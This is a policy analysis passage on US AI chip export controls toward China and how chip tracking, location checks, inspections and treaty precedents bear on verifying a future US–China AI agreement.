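Supporters of the controls argue that the United States should keep them until it has an agreement with China, because China would have less reason to accept limits on AI if it could buy all the chips it wanted. They also argue that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them would not restore China's trust.

Their opponents reply that leverage helps only a government that intends to use it, and that neither Biden nor Trump planned to trade the controls for an AI agreement. They think trust is scarcer than leverage, and that ending a hostile measure restores some trust.

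The H200 decision mostly supports the first group. It brought no visible gain in trust, and Washington can hardly ask for an AI commitment in return for a chip it has already agreed to sell for a tariff. Washington could withdraw the offer and then propose trading the chip for a commitment, but after the H20 ban Beijing would see this as more proof that American supplies are unreliable. Washington has lost little leverage so far, though, because China has taken few H200s, if any, and the United States still withholds the B200 and everything newer.

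### Are chips a good thing to bargain with?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington overestimates what it has to trade. The British think tank's reasons are that smugglers get round the controls, that developers can improve models through better algorithms as well as more hardware, and that the AI race increasingly depends on how quickly companies put models to use.

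Smuggling is the most serious of these problems for a bargain because it weakens the penalty for a breach. If Washington stopped deliveries, Chinese buyers could replace some of the chips with smuggled ones at a higher price. The point about algorithms is weaker, because better algorithms also make each chip more useful and Chinese laboratories still say they are short of compute.

If Chatham House is right that chips matter less than they used to, the United States would also lose less by selling them. Mallaby draws that conclusion because he sees little benefit in controls that keep China only about six months behind. Both sides can gain from a trade only if China values the chips more than Washington values withholding them. McGuire expects withholding them to become more valuable as models need more compute, so he would not trade them for any commitments Beijing is likely to offer.

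### Should chips stay out of the talks?

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, reject any "transactional quid pro quo" of chips for safety. They want specialists to exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, without either side making its precautions depend on the other's. They would follow the example of the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both governments already held that view, so they negotiated only when and how to state it. They also think the United States should not use safety talks to weaken Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to give up open models.

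McGuire reaches the same conclusion, although he wants much tighter controls. He told Mallaby that no government wants an AI model that makes biological weapons easy to build, so Washington should not have to offer China anything in return for helping to prevent one. Singer notes that the United States rejected a chips-for-safety deal in 2024 and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable".

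There is a Cold War precedent for helping a rival without requiring anything in return. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Matt Sheehan argues similarly at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that if a technique made AI models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. RAND is more cautious because some safety methods also make models more useful. It suggests starting with subjects such as incident reporting.

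Keeping chip controls separate from AI safety also protects the safety talks. A diplomat writing for ChinaTalk says unrelated issues have derailed past efforts. If Washington formally linked the two subjects, a dispute over a smuggling case could stop the two governments from warning each other about a dangerous model. Their first AI session in 2026 was part of a round of trade talks, so they have not kept the subjects entirely separate.

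The case for keeping chip controls out of AI negotiations is strongest for measures that both governments want anyway. The incident channel and the understanding on military AI do not seem to have required US concessions on chips. The case is weaker for limits on releasing open-weight models. Mallaby told The Wire China that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home but let foreigners download it, because it would do more damage to Western networks. China would then need a reason to give up that advantage. Without trading chip access, the United States could still offer to accept the same limit, as it did in its arms treaties with the Soviet Union, but Trump has so far refused to limit American AI.

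## Do the controls make an AI agreement easier or harder to verify?

The chip controls have created a market for tools that could also check compliance with an AI agreement, such as software that reports where a chip is. But they have also made China suspicious of those tools and given Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips. Restrictions on the chips themselves mostly make verification harder, while restrictions on chipmaking machines mostly make it easier because they keep production in a few factories.

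### Why count chips?

Inspectors checking a limit on AI development could look at algorithms, training data, finished models or computers. The first three are files, which anyone can copy without leaving a trace. Computers are easier to police, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains. A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can measure compute in operations. The most advanced chips also depend on only a handful of suppliers.

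Most detailed proposals therefore start with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven would keep a register of where chips are, and seven would send inspectors to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about threats to human survival, but their paper is mainly about where such schemes would fail.

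The hardest part, they conclude, is finding chips that nobody has declared, and the difficulty depends on the limit. The proposals that name a ceiling for a single training run put it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the H100 speed used in earlier examples, a violator would need:

| Ceiling (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a month | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
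| 10²⁴ | 960 | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 960,000 | 8 years |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s is roughly the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal. It draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government trying to hide a site could make it harder to spot.

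A ceiling of 10²⁷ would thus be much easier to police by satellite than one of 10²⁴. That advantage might not last, though, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and governments would have to lower the ceiling in response.

### From the factory to the data centre

The first check is to count chips as they leave the factory and follow them through the sales records that manufacturers and dealers already keep. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, however, and Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the chips.

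Paper records are also easy to forge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as the least effective way to establish where a chip ended up. Nvidia sells through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers, and the records often end with the resellers.

A location check asks the chip itself. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

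maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur should be about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If it replies to the landmark in five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the signal travel faster. With several landmarks, an inspector can narrow down the chip's location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

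The weak point is the key, because a smuggler who extracted it could use a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur to send responses in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognising individual processors by their physical characteristics as a further safeguard. Location checks also reveal nothing about a chip that is in a warehouse or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald still rate them as highly effective, and think exporters could introduce them within about a year using features already in current chips.

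Inspectors can settle many of the remaining doubts by visiting. They don't have to examine every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of the missing chips with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Inspectors have to make sure that the chips are real. US prosecutors allege that in the Supermicro case, smugglers filled a data centre with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one smuggler posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works. They also suggest demanding at short notice that an owner send back a few randomly chosen chips, which would be difficult for an owner who had already sold them to a smuggler.

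### Can a chip report what it is doing?

All these checks show where chips are. To verify a limit on training, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, and the technology for that is much less mature. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

| Method | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | how many chips exist and who bought them | in use |
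| Satellite images | where large data centres are | in use |
| On-site inspection | whether declared chips are present and working | in use |
| Location checks | roughly where a working chip is | available as software, new to export enforcement |
| Sensors outside the chip | what kind of work it is doing | research |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside the chip | how much it has calculated | research, no working prototype |

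An H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers added the counters to find faults, and an owner who controlled the chip's software might falsify them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which would let the chip work only while it had a valid allowance of operations. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

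Sensors outside the chip could arrive sooner because they don't require a new chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 as it trained models, served users and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, training was hidden inside work declared as serving, as a real violator might do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks at the data link between an entire cluster and the outside world. In earlier research on cooperative data centres, software recognised AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested such software against operators trying to fool it.

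The broadest plan combines several of these methods so that if one fails, the others still work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers believe states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but only after significant progress on the research problems listed in the paper.

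### How export enforcement helps

The United States has a reason to track chips now, whereas nobody will build an inspection system for an AI treaty that does not exist. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test tools that a later agreement could adopt. Enforcement also trains people. BIS already approves laboratories to test H200s bound for China, and they suggest that the bureau could accredit private auditors to visit data centres. But BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

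The controls on chipmaking machines help verification because, as long as China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, most of the world's AI chips will come from factories whose output is fairly easy to count. The members of an agreement could also refuse chips to outsiders, as O'Keefe proposes. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that such an arrangement seems difficult to protect against a member that later leaves.

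Much of this experience would still need adapting, because export enforcement works in one direction, with Washington checking other people's chips. An AI agreement would require the United States and China to check each other, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how they would do that.

### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025, China's government treated a proposed American location check for AI chips as a threat to its security. The Chip Security Act, then before Congress, would have required such checks on exported chips. On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern.

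Two days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on social media that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, hidden functions that let an outsider control a device or collect data from it. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia.

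Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The statement mentioned the American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risks in the H20 and submit documents. A summons is not a penalty in Chinese law, but Nvidia had reason to worry. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed the American memory maker Micron and failed it within two months, after which some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's products.

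The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August it argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that nobody should build such functions into chips, because hackers would find them too. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way in and turned out to have serious flaws. But Nvidia accepted one kind of monitoring, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

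The denial did not help sales. On 10 August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and told readers they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially for government work. Nvidia then told some suppliers to suspend work on the chip, as Liu reported in *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases*. Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions* (2025) reported that by November Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30 per cent complete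 had to remove any foreign ones.

The regulator does not seem to have published any evidence of a backdoor. Its statement relied on a bill that had not passed and on remarks about what was technically possible. The accusation also suited Beijing, which wanted companies to buy from Huawei. A location check would not have threatened an H20 that was legally in China, since it would only have confirmed that the chip was where Nvidia had sold it.

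The fear of remote shutdown is more reasonable. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, which would let an authority disable chips. Arms control researchers may see these as a way to enforce an agreement, but a Chinese official could fairly ask who would control them. After the H20 dispute, Chinese officials will probably ask the same question about any American proposal to put a monitoring device in a Chinese data centre, even if the device can only take measurements.

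### Nvidia's new checks

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced software that can estimate where its chips are. Installation was optional, and Nvidia repeated that its processors contained no tracking hardware. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the software uses the delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers to estimate the chip's location, about as accurately as an internet address locates a computer. By May 2026, the software was generally available as Fleet Intelligence.

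It stopped being optional for some customers on 30 November 2026. Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, meaning specialist companies that rent out AI chips. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company also said it would:

- keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there
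- apply the new US rule on rented chips worldwide
- appoint a chief compliance officer and set up a national security team with former government staff

The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, so Nvidia had an obvious reason to look strict. So far the tool runs on just over 100,000 processors, less than 2 per cent of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore are among those likely to notice the change.

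This is useful progress for verification because it should provide evidence of how well location checks work on large numbers of chips whose owners may want to cheat. Beijing can also easily present it as proof that it was right in 2025. Within a year, software that Nvidia had described as optional became compulsory for a group of foreign customers, with an American agency auditing the results.

The method could be made neutral. It relies on the speed of light, so it works no matter who owns the landmark servers, and China could check American chips using its own servers in a third country. The chips could also reveal less about their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a device that would work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. But both governments would have to trust the key that Nvidia puts inside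 the chip.

### What if China uses its own chips?

Nvidia's tools don't work on Huawei chips. As Chinese data centres switch to domestic processors, American companies have records of a shrinking share of the country's compute. Published estimates of Chinese chip output in 2026 already differ by about 630,000 H100-equivalents. That much compute could reach the 10²⁷ ceiling in about seven weeks.

China's chip production is still concentrated, though. Few Chinese factories can make advanced processors, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory is infeasible for now. Inspectors could therefore count new Ascend chips at the factories if Beijing let them in. Chips already made would be harder to count, because inspectors would have to reconstruct past output from records that the Chinese government could alter. Nuclear inspectors in North Korea had a similar task in 1992. Their samples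 did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made, and North Korea refused to let them into two sites that might have explained the difference.

Smuggling makes an accurate count harder still. Without the chip controls, Chinese companies would have bought most of their Nvidia chips openly, and Nvidia's sales records would show who had them. Because of the controls, hundreds of thousands of chips now belong to owners with good reason to hide them. An agreement might need a US amnesty for companies that declare smuggled chips, though American prosecutors and members of Congress would dislike this.

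Sensors outside the chip could suit a world with two supply chains because they do not depend on the manufacturer's keys. But researchers would have to repeat their measurements on Ascend chips, and few American laboratories can legally obtain these chips or use them without worrying about US export rules.

### What has China accepted in other treaties?

Countries could verify an agreement without American tracking tools by relying on inspections, jointly built devices or their own intelligence gathering. China has accepted inspections more often than one might expect given its secrecy.

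The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China joined as a founding member in 1997. China declared its former weapons facilities, and international inspectors have since made hundreds of visits to Chinese sites, including ordinary chemical plants. Like data centres, these plants are commercial, full of trade secrets and capable of both civilian and military work. The inspectors follow agreed procedures that let the owner cover anything irrelevant to the inspection. The convention also allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. China argued for tight limits on this right during the negotiations, and no country has used it.

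China has been more guarded about nuclear sites. Under an agreement in force since 1989, the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect civilian facilities that China lists, but not military ones. An AI agreement on the same terms would cover Alibaba's data centres and leave out the army's.

China has also accepted a verified military limit, in a treaty signed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in April 1997. The treaty capped the troops and weapons that each side could keep within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, and the parties agreed to exchange data and inspect each other's forces. The limits were mutual and did not cover China's most important weapons.

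There is less experience with shared devices. When China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, it agreed to host monitoring stations that meet an international standard and send their data to Vienna. The first was not certified until December 2016. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, which they demonstrated in Beijing in 1998. The exchanges collapsed the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. For AI, Ansari recommends devices that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no device can fully resist a determined state.

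Beijing is most hostile to intelligence gathering. In the test ban negotiations, it resisted letting countries use their own intelligence as grounds for demanding an inspection. When it signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed using verification as a pretext for espionage that infringed its sovereignty. But China can't stop American satellites from photographing its data centres, and Washington would watch them whatever an agreement said. Satellites would help enforce a high limit on training, but they can't reveal what a known data centre is computing.

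Both countries would have to accept inspections, which could be as difficult for Washington as for Beijing. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into US law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. An AI agreement would require American companies to admit Chinese inspectors to the data centres where they train their most valuable models.
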